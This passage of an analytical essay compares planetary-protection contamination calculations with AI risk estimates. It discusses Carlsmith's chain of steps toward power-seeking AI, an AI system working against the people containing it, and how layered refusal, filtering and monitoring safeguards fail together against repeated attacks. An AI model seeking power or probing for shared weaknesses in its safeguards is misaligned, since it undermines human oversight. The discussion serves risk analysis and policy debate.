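The radiation dose matters almost as much. At 6 megarads the result is 3.8 × 10^-3, far above the limit, and at 8 megarads it is about 10^-7. Laboratories can measure how microbes respond to radiation, which could make this part of the calculation more reliable. The group warned that its values were only illustrative.

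### COSPAR's extension to other icy moons

COSPAR adopted the limit for Europa and held two workshops in 2009, in Vienna and Pasadena, on how to extend it. *Planetary Protection for JEO and JGO* (2010), a set of European Space Agency (ESA) slides on two proposed Jupiter orbiters, reports broad agreement on which moons deserved the most concern. Scientists disagreed about how, and how fast, material moves between the surface and the water below. Those rates are needed to calculate a probability of contamination, but not to sort moons into groups by level of concern.

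In March 2011 COSPAR formally adopted the 10^-4 limit for icy bodies in the outer solar system. Missions to Europa and Saturn's moon Enceladus had to meet it with measures such as removing microbes. For Ganymede, Titan, Triton, Pluto and other large bodies there, a team could stay in Category II by showing that its mission was below the limit.

The calculation was flexible, as the case of Juno, a NASA spacecraft sent to Jupiter in 2011, shows. According to *Europa planetary protection for Juno Jupiter Orbiter*, engineers planned to end the mission by steering the craft into Jupiter and estimated the chance that this would fail. They also simulated where the craft might drift and how much radiation its microbes would receive. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Planetary Protection Requirements for Spacecraft Missions* (2012) reports that Juno met the limit only after its team added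 another factor, the chance that microbes would survive a high-speed crash into Europa.

Adding this factor was reasonable, because microbes die in a crash at several kilometres per second and engineers can simulate such a crash. But a team whose estimate is above the limit has more reason to look for missing factors that would lower it than for mistakes that would raise it.

### The yes-or-no questions of 2012

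NASA asked the National Research Council to review the method and suggest better values for its factors. The committee concluded there was no defensible way to improve them, and the National Academies published the committee's case for abandoning the multiplication.

Multiplying some of the factors together counts the same deaths twice. Suppose one microbe in ten survives the vacuum of space and one in 1,000 survives the radiation. Multiplying the two gives one survivor in 10,000. But the microbes that survive the radiation may be the same ones that survive the vacuum, and then the true figure is one in 1,000. In that case the product is ten times too low and makes the mission look safer than it is.

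Dependence between organisms has the opposite effect, as Harrison and North had argued for Mars. All the microbes on a spacecraft share one crash site. In the example from 2000, the chance of landing at an active site was 1 in 10, so the chance of contamination could not exceed 1 in 10, however many microbes were aboard.

The committee also doubted the starting number, because the standard spore count gives no information about microbes that are sensitive to heat but resistant to radiation. It thought that, of all the factors, only the chance of landing at an active site could perhaps be estimated to within an order of magnitude.

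In place of the product, the committee proposed seven questions, which the National Academies summarize:

1. Does the body lack liquid water?
2. Does it lack any of the chemical elements that life needs?
3. Are its physical conditions outside the known limits of Earth life?
4. Does it lack a usable source of chemical energy?
5. Is the chance that the spacecraft touches a habitable place within 1,000 years below 10^-4?
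6. Does it lack the complex nutrients that dried and irradiated microbes would need to recover?
7. Would five hours at 60 °C kill every kind of microbe that could grow there?

If current data support a "yes" to any of the first six questions, the mission needs only routine cleaning and monitoring. If only the seventh answer is "yes", the spacecraft needs moderate heating. If every answer is "no", the team has to heat the whole spacecraft above 110 °C for 30 hours, or NASA may have to cancel the mission. The committee thought only Europa, Enceladus and Neptune's moon Triton raised special concern.

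With these questions, scientists don't have to multiply guesses, but a single mistaken "yes" can release a mission. If a body is habitable and scientists have a 5 percent chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each of the first six questions, the chance of at least one mistake is 26 percent, assuming the mistakes are independent. The committee required a scientific consensus for each answer but did not specify numerically how certain that consensus had to be.

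The committee's method can also be too strict, because it cannot combine several moderately good reasons for thinking a mission is safe. Three independent conditions that each have a 1 in 100 chance of being met have a 1 in a million chance of all being met. The method gives this no weight unless scientists are willing to treat at least one of the conditions as settled.

The committee kept a probability in the fifth question but removed the biology from it. Calculating this probability requires estimates of geology and of where a spacecraft might crash, but no spore count or Pg.

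### One limit for several different events

The committee kept 10^-4 without being able to justify it. In 1967, Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg described how the Florence group had arrived at the figure, using estimates for a programme of Mars landers. The National Research Council was therefore not quite right in writing that the historical literature did not record why COSPAR had chosen it. But the derivation does not support applying the same figure to Europa.

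The committee considered instead requiring spacecraft to add less contamination than meteorite impacts may naturally carry from Earth to other worlds, but it feared that this standard might rule out exploring the icy moons. It kept 10^-4 because past missions had shown that engineers could meet it, and because a new figure would have distracted from the faults in the method.

It also set a 1,000-year protection period for icy bodies, a length it described as arbitrary. It called this period consistent with the 10^-4 limit if each body received no more than one mission per decade. At that rate, a body could receive 100 missions in 1,000 years, and if each just met the limit, together they would have about a 1 percent chance of contaminating it. That is ten times COSPAR's general limit, although the general limit doesn't apply where COSPAR has set a specific one.

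The figure of 10^-4 has stayed the same while the event it applies to has changed.

| Rule | Event with a chance limited to 10^-4 |
|---|---|
| COSPAR, 1964 | A Mars lander carries any living organism |
| NASA's allocation for Viking | One spacecraft contaminates Mars |
| National Research Council, 2000 | A mission contaminates Europa's ocean, counting only organisms that multiply in the sample calculation |
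| COSPAR, 2021 | A mission contaminates liquid water beneath Europa or Enceladus |
| COSPAR, 2026, to enter Category II | Any part of the spacecraft reaches a place warmer than −28 °C inside an icy world |
| COSPAR, 2026, for Category III | A living organism reaches such a place |

These events differ greatly in likelihood. In the sample calculation of 2000, for example, leaving out growth raises the result a millionfold.

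Brent Sherwood, who managed the planning of solar system science missions at JPL, said in *Don't Ignore Ethical Aspects of Planetary Protection, Scientists Say* that he and his co-authors found the history of the number "unsatisfying". Biology had advanced, and spacecraft were about to explore worlds with vast amounts of water. His criticism concerns the acceptable risk, so a better method of calculation would not resolve it.

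### COSPAR's rules of 2026

COSPAR did not adopt the seven questions. In its 2021 policy, it still asked for a calculation with nearly the same factors that the 2012 committee had criticized, including the survival and growth of microbes. It did adopt the committee's 1,000-year period, counted from the start of this century.

The version that COSPAR's Bureau approved in November 2025 divides the calculation into two stages. In the first, a team estimates the chance that any part of its spacecraft will reach a place warmer than −28 °C within the 1,000 years. If the chance is below 10^-4, the mission can enter Category II. This is close to the committee's fifth question. The team has to consider the chance of a crash, assume the worst angle and speed of impact, and work out how debris could move through the ice, but it doesn't need to know anything about microbes.

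COSPAR replaced liquid water with temperature as the test because the old test could have led to protecting pockets of brine too cold for anything from Earth to grow in.

Whether a mission meets a numerical limit can depend on how many years the limit covers. A study of Ganymede that COSPAR cites found that debris would take at least 7,000 years to reach ice warm enough for microbes to grow, so a Ganymede mission easily passes when the limit covers 1,000 years. Under the open-ended protection that the majority wanted for Europa in 2000, the same finding would only show that contamination takes a long time.

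COSPAR expects missions to Europa and Enceladus to fail the first stage, because both moons may have water near the surface. The mission teams must then show that the chance of a living organism reaching a warm place is below 10^-4. This second stage uses the spore count and the survival factors again. The limit applies to delivering an organism, whether or not it multiplies, so Pg should not matter. But COSPAR lists "survival and proliferation" among the factors to address, so it is unclear whether a team may use a low chance of growth to meet the limit.

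### How Europa Clipper met the limit

Europa Clipper, which NASA launched in October 2024, will orbit Jupiter and fly past Europa many times. NASA put it in Category III and required the chance of contamination to be below 10^-4. *Europa Clipper Planetary Protection Probabilistic Risk Assessment Summary* (2024) describes the model that the project's team at JPL built to show compliance and to decide how thoroughly to clean the spacecraft before launch.

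The model's three parts cover the failures that could make the spacecraft hit an icy moon, the time geological activity would take to carry debris down to liquid water, and the deaths of microbes between Earth and the ocean. In autumn 2018, outside specialists reviewed inputs such as radiation, the turnover of Europa's surface and the resistance of microbes, according to *Protecting ocean worlds* (2022).

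For an earlier design of the mission, engineers simulated what would happen if the spacecraft failed after each planned manoeuvre. They followed the drifting craft until it hit a moon, fell into Jupiter, escaped, or received enough radiation to sterilise it. They repeated this many times to estimate the chance of a crash after each failure.

Some invented numbers show why this helps. If there is a 1 in 50 chance of losing control of the spacecraft, and a 1 in 20 chance that it then hits Europa, the chance of a crash is 1 in 1,000. The mission meets the limit if fewer than one crash in ten would contaminate the ocean. If engineers make a crash ten times less likely, the mission meets the limit even if every crash would contaminate the ocean.

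The team used geological reasoning to lower Clipper's estimated probability of contamination further, by two to five orders of magnitude. For example, if Europa's surface is 50 million years old on average, the chance that fresh activity buries a given spot within 1,000 years is about 1 in 50,000. This kind of reasoning was critical to showing that Clipper complied.

The same figure shows why the structure of the calculation matters. Suppose that 375 living microbes would reach the ocean if the crash site were buried in time, as in the example from 2000. The expected number reaching it is then 375 ÷ 50,000, or 0.0075, which is 75 times the limit. But all the microbes share one crash site, so the chance that any reach the ocean is at most 1 in 50,000, five times below the limit. Unlike the old product of factors, a model that follows whole crashes accounts for this.

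A spacecraft could still contaminate the ocean much sooner than the average age of the surface suggests if it hit a highly active area, and the task group of 2000 thought such areas might cover as much as a tenth of Europa. Scientists can narrow this uncertainty by mapping Europa, as Clipper will do, but they have no comparable way to measure how an unidentified microbe would grow in an ocean that nobody has sampled.

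### Samples from Mars

For samples that might contain life, COSPAR imposes an "absolute prohibition of destructive impact" during return to Earth. If a seal on the sample container may have failed and the team cannot sterilize the sample, the spacecraft must not come back. The 2021 policy also required reviews before launch, before departure from Mars and before the final approach to Earth.

COSPAR sets no acceptable probability of an accidental release. But no engineer can guarantee that a capsule will never break, so designers need a figure to work to. Olsson-Francis, Sephton and colleagues list Mars sample return among the missions that still use a probabilistic approach, and ESA's handbook for engineers (2026) has a section on the possible release of unsterilized material.

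Under a limit on release, any escape counts as a failure, so nobody has to answer the hardest biological questions, which are whether Mars has life and whether that life could harm anything on Earth.

The engineering estimates can still be wrong if failures are linked. Suppose officials allow a 1 in a million chance of release. If the chance of a hard landing is 1 in 10,000 and the chance of a leak in the container is 1 in 1,000, multiplying them gives 1 in 10 million, and the design passes. But if one hard landing in 50 cracks the container, the chance of release is 2 in a million, and the design fails. Engineers can find such links by dropping test capsules.

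### Whether Mars should follow

Some engineers want to use models like Clipper's for Mars as well. They argue that a model would let projects compare ways of protecting the planet, and that this matters more as NASA works with private companies and prepares to send people there. They point to their success with Clipper and with designs for a Europa lander.

Crewed missions are a good reason to reconsider spore limits. People carry huge and changing populations of microbes, and COSPAR accepts that nobody can fully specify in advance which microbes a crewed ship may carry. A limit of 300,000 spores makes little sense for such a ship, so planners will have to ask how microbes might escape and where they could go.

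In 2021, COSPAR specified no format for contamination calculations. In 2026, it added that teams may consider probabilistic risk assessments or assurance cases (structured, evidence-based arguments that a system meets its safety goals). It also states that a mission can control biological contamination either by calculating a probability or by measuring how clean the spacecraft is. Its rules for robotic Mars landers still contain the spore limits.

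The 2012 committee's objections apply more strongly to Mars than to Clipper. Clipper's team could rely on a crash being unlikely and on ice moving slowly. A Mars lander reaches the surface on purpose, and some of its microbes escape soon afterwards. Better simulations of spacecraft failures do little to reduce that risk, so the chance of contamination again depends on whether the microbes can grow.

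A model for Mars could partly avoid estimating the probability of growth (Pg) by copying COSPAR's approach to icy worlds. It would estimate the chance that a living microbe reaches a place warm and wet enough for growth, and count every such arrival as contamination. Scientists would then need to know where those places are and how far dust can carry a living spore. They can study both without releasing Earth microbes on Mars, but they have not yet mapped the small underground pockets where water is most likely.

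## Probability estimates of AI risk compared with the contamination formula

A contamination model for Mars estimates the probability of one kind of event, in which life from Earth reaches a suitable place and perhaps grows there. Estimates of AI risk cover events that differ widely from one another. In these estimates, "probability" can mean a forecaster's guess about human extinction or the share of volunteers who completed a laboratory exercise, so an objection to one estimate may not apply to another.

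The table separates four kinds of estimate and gives a rough counterpart for each in planetary protection.

| Kind of estimate | How people obtain it | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Elicited figure | Ask experts for the probability of the whole event | The 1970 review's best estimate of Pg |
| Chain of steps | Judge each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply | The contamination formula |
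| Scenario model | Describe particular ways the harm could happen and estimate the inputs from test results | The 1974 reassessment of Viking |
| Observed frequency | Run trials and count the outcomes | Laboratory tests of how many spores survive heating |

An estimate of AI risk also depends on how the event is defined. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that a single interaction with an AI system rarely causes harm, but that harm is much more likely over a year of interactions. Suppose people hold a billion conversations a year, each with an independent one in a billion chance of leading to a serious harm. The chance of at least one such harm in a year is then 63 percent. COSPAR made a similar distinction when it set one limit for each spacecraft and another for all missions to a planet.

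The probability of growth (Pg) dominated the result of the contamination formula, and nobody could measure it. Some of the AI estimates have a similar term, though it is sometimes hard to identify.

### Figures elicited from experts

In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) spent months trying to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, report the two groups' estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

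| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The median estimates of AI experts and superforecasters differ by a factor of eight. High estimates from the experts are at least 100 times low estimates from the superforecasters. Published values of Pg for Mars varied far more, but they came from different years. Much of the change in Pg followed new evidence, whereas few people in the tournament changed their minds.

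A single figure has no separate terms, so nobody can say which part of it is weakest. Someone who hears "3 percent" cannot tell whether the forecaster doubts that very powerful AI will ever exist, or expects it to exist and trusts people to control it. These two views call for different precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the forecasters' written reasons were mostly speculation, such as the idea that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and kill everyone by accident. In effect, the whole figure is comparable to Pg in the contamination formula.

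An elicited estimate of AI risk also combines the danger with people's expected response to it, as a reader of their essay pointed out. A contamination calculation gave the risk from a particular lander after a particular treatment, so engineers could compare 20 hours of heating with 30. An estimate that the risk of extinction is 3 percent already includes a guess about what precautions companies and governments will take, so it cannot show how much any one precaution would help.

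### A chain of conditional steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) divided one route to catastrophe into six steps. He gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand what power would let them do | 65% |
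| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |
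| **All six** | **About 5%** |

He published these figures in April 2021. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent, so the table illustrates the method, not his later view.

Even in 2021 he called the numbers unstable. When he tried low and high values for each step, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

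Revising any one of the six probabilities cannot raise the result as much as revising Pg could. The lowest are 40 percent, so if one of those steps were certain, the product would rise only two and a half times, to about 13 percent. A lower estimate for one step, however, could reduce the product by any factor. If safe systems turn out to be easy to build and the third probability is really 1 in 1,000, the product falls to about 0.01 percent. An estimate of 40 percent may therefore look moderate but could be as uncertain as Pg.

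The third and fifth steps are the most likely counterparts to Pg, the probability that microbes would grow on Mars. Researchers can test whether current AI systems seek power, but the third step also covers more capable systems that they cannot test yet. The most direct test of the fifth step would be the catastrophe itself, just as the most direct test of Pg would be to release microbes on Mars.

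Each probability takes the earlier steps as given, so multiplying them does not assume that the steps are independent. Harrison and North had recommended this kind of chain for rare events. But Carlsmith warned that people find it hard to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier steps had come true, so they may treat the steps as less connected than they are. If he had given the fourth step 40 percent because he forgot to account for the earlier steps, the product would have been 3 percent instead of 5.

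The result can also depend on how many steps someone divides the argument into. The estimates for Jupiter fell partly because a later committee added a requirement, and Carlsmith recognized the same danger in his own method. As a check, he regrouped the argument into three steps with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again give about 5 percent. The check is weak because he made both versions and admitted he had grown used to thinking in six steps. He also noted that a catastrophe could happen without all six steps being true, and would have added a percentage point or two for that.

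In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a contest about AI forecasts, Bates objects to giving a single number for the risk. He mainly argues that averages mislead when the terms being multiplied are uncertain by orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6 percent. In his model, the risk is more likely than not to be below 3 percent, whereas the contest treated 7 to 35 percent as the ordinary range of uncertainty.

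Suppose there is a nine in ten chance that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 1 percent and a one in ten chance that it is 50 percent. The risk is probably 1 percent, but the average is 5.9 percent. The overall chance of a catastrophe is the average, for the same reason that the contamination formula needed the mean of Pg. The spread is still worth reporting because it shows how valuable it would be to find out which case is true.

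### A scenario model fed with test scores

The nuclear industry has used probabilistic risk assessment since the 1970s. Analysts break an accident into smaller failures, give each a probability and combine them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains why the method does not transfer easily to AI. The method assumes that analysts can list most of the ways a system might fail, which is realistic for a reactor with known components. This is harder for a general-purpose AI system, which works in open-ended settings, can produce errors that are hard to recognize, and reaches its answers in ways engineers cannot easily follow.

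The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but does not define the term. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 specialists and found no consensus on what state-of-the-art risk modelling should be. They describe one adaptation of the nuclear method that puts risks into bands instead of giving exact probabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little research that gives explicit measures or estimates of risk for the most advanced systems.

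One of the most detailed attempts so far concerns cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind, they calculated

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

They first estimated these inputs for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then asked how the inputs would change if the attackers had an AI system that could solve particular tasks from two benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). For a model of ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, nine cybersecurity experts each answered this question for ten inputs at five levels of difficulty, giving 50 estimates per expert. The experts discussed their answers in a workshop and then revised them. For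 the other eight models, a language model gave the estimates while playing five invented experts.

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected losses were higher with the AI systems of late 2025 than without AI. The model's four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty. By that measure, none of them is comparable to Pg, the probability of growth, which was the main source of uncertainty in the contamination formula.

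But nearly every estimate of AI's effect depends on the same kind of judgement, about what a benchmark score means for real attacks. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data connect the two. This judgement therefore plays the role of Pg, the probability of growth in the contamination formula, but it is spread across the factors instead of confined to one. If an expert reads too much into the scores and sets all four factors twice as high as they should be, the expected loss will be sixteen times too high.

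Another weakness is that in the two scenarios where AI seemed to reduce losses, part of the reduction came from the shape of the estimated ranges. The simulated experts' answers suggested that AI tools might hinder very skilled attackers, but their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the original ones. This cut off the rare, very large losses and lowered the average. Rare, high values likewise accounted for most of the mean of Pg.

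For the ransomware model, Murray and colleagues could compare human and simulated experts, and in some cases the humans expected an increase in total risk more than ten times larger than the simulated experts did. They advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions, but think comparisons between estimates can already help people set priorities. This is reasonable where the same error affects both sides of a comparison and cancels out, as an unknown Pg does when engineers compare two ways of cleaning one lander. Comparing different kinds of attack is less safe, because a benchmark may be more informative about one than about another.

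An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), defends relying on experts by citing the lack of precedents, and notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also asks experts for estimates for power plants. But reactor specialists can draw on decades of operating experience.

### A frequency observed in a trial

Some terms can be measured directly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems help beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave about half of them, chosen at random, access to the leading language models of mid-2025 without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The others had only the rest of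 the internet. Everyone worked without human guidance in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). These were too few successes to tell whether AI helped or hindered, so Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the beginners' chance of success by about a quarter or raised it to more than two and a half times what it was without AI.

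The interval is wide for a trial of this size and effort, but its upper end is only 3.5 times its lower end. A larger trial could narrow it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6.6 to 9.3 percent, researchers would need roughly 1,200 people in each group, more than fifteen times as many as took part. That would be expensive, but researchers know how to do it, whereas recruiting more people could not have reduced the uncertainty in Pg.

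The trial also checks the kind of judgement that the cyberattack model needs. Language models beat experts on some written biology tests, yet they gave beginners only modest help in the lab. They helped more with starting tasks than with finishing them. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

But 1.42 is a ratio, so a risk estimate also needs a baseline to multiply it by. Suppose that without AI, the yearly chance of a beginner making and releasing a dangerous virus is somewhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. Even a perfectly measured ratio would then leave the yearly risk uncertain by a factor of a thousand. The baseline is a term like Pg in the risk estimate, although the trial itself has no such term. AI might also change how many people try, which a trial with recruited volunteers cannot measure.

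### Safeguards that fail together

Multiplying probabilities without checking whether they depend on each other caused errors in planetary protection. It can also cause errors in estimates of AI risk, usually in the opposite direction.

Suppose a company trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, filters its answers and monitors its users. Each safeguard fails against 10 percent of attacks, and an attack succeeds only if all three fail. One attack in 1,000 succeeds if the failures are independent, but one in ten succeeds if the same attacks defeat every safeguard. The middle row of the table covers the case in which one attack in 100 defeats all three for a common reason and the failures are otherwise independent.

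| How the failures are linked | At least one safeguard fails | All three fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 27% | 0.1% |
| Partly shared | 26% | 1.1% |
| Fully shared | 10% | 10% |

NASA overstated the risk from Mars landers by assuming independence, but making the same assumption about safeguards understates the risk from AI. Contamination needs only one microbe to grow, so it resembles the first column, where links make the outcome less likely. An attack needs every safeguard to fail, so it belongs in the second column, where links make the outcome more likely.

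In the middle row, the shared weakness affects only 1 percent of attacks but makes success eleven times as likely as it would be under independence.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point about techniques for making AI systems behave as intended. Ten techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, and once in ten if they always failed together. In the second case, a single technique that fails 1 percent of the time would be safer than all ten. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques with seven general ways of failing and tentatively concluded that many weaknesses are shared. For example, developers may abandon several techniques at once if those techniques make their systems less useful, and several that worked on weaker systems might stop working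 after a sudden jump in ability. On this view, adding a less reliable technique can reduce risk more than adding a more reliable one, if the less reliable technique does not share the others' weaknesses.

Their analysis is theoretical, but experiments can measure some of the links. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared programs that people had written separately for the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because programmers with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places. Nogueira and colleagues found the same pattern in code that twelve AI models wrote for 224 problems. Taking a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent failures. The study, a preprint,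 shows that different AI models are poor substitutes for independent checks, but it concerns ordinary programming and does not show how often safety measures fail together.

Attackers can make the problem worse by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past all three safeguards, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is 63 percent. An attacker can also learn from each failure and look for the shared weakness, which a microbe on a lander does not do. Carlsmith draws a similar contrast between nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread, and an AI system that works against the people trying to contain it.

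### Whether the estimates should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasting as an academic exercise and an aid to private decisions. They object to governments using estimates of extinction risk to justify burdensome rules, such as restrictions on publishing AI models openly. A government that limits what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and in their view a probability counts as a reason only if someone can explain where it came from.

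They consider how a forecaster might convince a sceptic. Insurers can point to past accidents, and astronomers can combine a physical theory with records of small asteroid impacts. Extinction from AI has no close precedent and no comparable theory. The forecaster can only point to a good record on other questions, such as elections, and that skill may not carry over to predicting extinction from AI.

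They add that a forecaster's track record would not reveal whether they exaggerate small risks. In their thought experiment, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another also knows it but never gives a probability below 1 percent. They calculate that reliably showing the first to be better would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

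This part of the argument is much weaker than it looks, because it depends on the two people forecasting different sets of events. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough under either rule. Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. Suppose someone gives 1 percent to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, whereas if 1 percent were right, the chance of none happening would be only 5 percent. A tournament would still need hundreds of questions about very unlikely events, and success on them might not carry over to AI. The lack of precedents is a stronger objection than the number of questions needed.

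Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or forecast it. Carlsmith concedes this about himself and the people he talks to most. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk because, they argue, those who want restrictions bear the burden of proof. Sagan and colleagues had placed that burden on those who wanted looser rules. As with Mars, who should bear it depends on whether a needless restriction or a missing one would do more damage.

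A reader of the essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would increase it. They recommend policies that suit a range of possible risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked whether policies should also do some good if the risk is high.

Other defenders of the numbers point to their uses. Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, argues in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because others can check who was right about AI progress, and that probabilities work alongside scenarios and verbal predictions. Carlsmith preferred rough numbers to phrases such as "significant risk" because they make disagreements easier to discuss. Murray and colleagues published their numbers so that other experts could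 say which input they thought was wrong. These are good reasons to publish a chain or a scenario model, but much weaker reasons to publish a bare survey figure, which gives a critic no input to dispute.

An unreliable estimate can still guide a decision if it is accurate enough to show which side of a threshold the risk is on. Suppose a precaution would halve the chance of a catastrophe, and the loss from the catastrophe would be 1,000 times the cost of the precaution. The precaution is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.2 percent. The median AI expert and the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament would both support it, although their estimates differ by a factor of eight. If the precaution cost ten times as much, the risk would have to be above 2 percent, and only the AI expert would still support it. Barengoltz and colleagues had found that Pg similarly affected a mission only when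 it crossed one of a few boundaries.

This does not justify every use of the estimates. A superforecaster whose estimate is at the low end might reject even the cheap precaution, and someone also has to choose a value for the loss. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if people count every future life that extinction would prevent, the loss becomes so large that almost any probability justifies almost any cost. The probability estimate then no longer affects the decision, however careful it is.

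### Differences between the two cases

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of planetary protection with estimates of AI risk, though one could easily have gone unnoticed. People looking for precedents for AI more often turn to nuclear power. Jackson and colleagues take the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as their main inspiration, and RAND, a research organisation, includes nuclear technology among four historical examples of governance that might inform rules for AI.

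Nobody has observed Earth life contaminating another planet, but people have already used AI in cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues cite cases from 2025 in which AI systems meaningfully helped attackers, and they see cybersecurity as a possible early warning of wider risks.

These cases are more direct evidence than anyone had for Pg. A single Earth microbe growing on Mars would have refuted the claim that growth there was practically impossible. Similarly, the cyberattacks refute the view that AI gives attackers no useful help.

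These cases do not supply a frequency, because attackers reveal little, and mostly about their successes, while some victims keep quiet to protect their reputations. The cases also involve people misusing AI, whereas Carlsmith's fourth step concerns systems that seek power themselves, so even a complete count of such attacks would be little help in estimating the probability of that step. The blogger titotal similarly argues, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, that a trend in past deaths from AI would probably suggest a very low chance of extinction, but would describe current technology, while people worry mainly about what comes later.

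AI also changes much faster than Mars does. Viking's measurements lowered the estimates of Pg by revealing conditions that had existed all along. The trial with beginners tested models from mid-2025, and developers had released newer ones by the time the results appeared in February 2026. Measuring the older models more precisely would not show how much the newer ones help.

Planetary protection engineers did not know Pg, but they could compensate for a higher value by heating the lander longer, which had a roughly predictable effect. AI developers have no treatment whose effect they can predict this well. They can add another safeguard, but how much it helps depends on how often it fails at the same time as the existing ones.

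## AI capability levels compared with mission categories

AI developers and regulators rely more on classes than on probabilities. Companies test each new AI model for dangerous abilities and apply stated safeguards once it passes a capability threshold. European law sorts AI systems by what people use them for and by how much computation developers used to train them.

### What puts an AI system in a class

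OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels for each of the three abilities the company tracks in its models: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. A model is at the High level if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and at the Critical level if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or seriously injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

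In biology, a High model gives beginners meaningful help with making a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. A Critical model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or could run the whole process through laboratory equipment without human help. For cyberattacks, a model is Critical if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems and turn them into working attacks by itself, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

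OpenAI's rules require adequate safeguards before a High model is released. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. The automated tests have cut-off scores, but the final decision reflects "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. Their first task is to examine safeguards and check whether models behave as intended, so OpenAI still assigns the levels itself. NASA also checked its own missions, but against limits that COSPAR had adopted.

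The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains two separate schemes. The first sorts systems mainly by purpose. It bans some uses, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. For some other systems, such as chatbots, the main requirement is to tell users that they are dealing with AI. The law places few requirements on the rest.

The second scheme covers general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below this threshold as posing systemic risk.

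| Scheme | What sorts a mission or system | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| COSPAR's categories | Interest of the target body and planned contact | Space agencies, using COSPAR's policy and scientific advice | Documents, cleaning, limits on spores or crashes |
| OpenAI's levels | Dangerous abilities | OpenAI's leadership | Safeguards before release, and during development at Critical |
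| AI Act, uses | Mainly purpose | Lawmakers define the classes and companies apply them | Anything from no new duties to a ban |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Computation used in training, or designation | The European Commission | Risk assessment, incident reports, protection against theft |

### Whether capability plays the part of the target body

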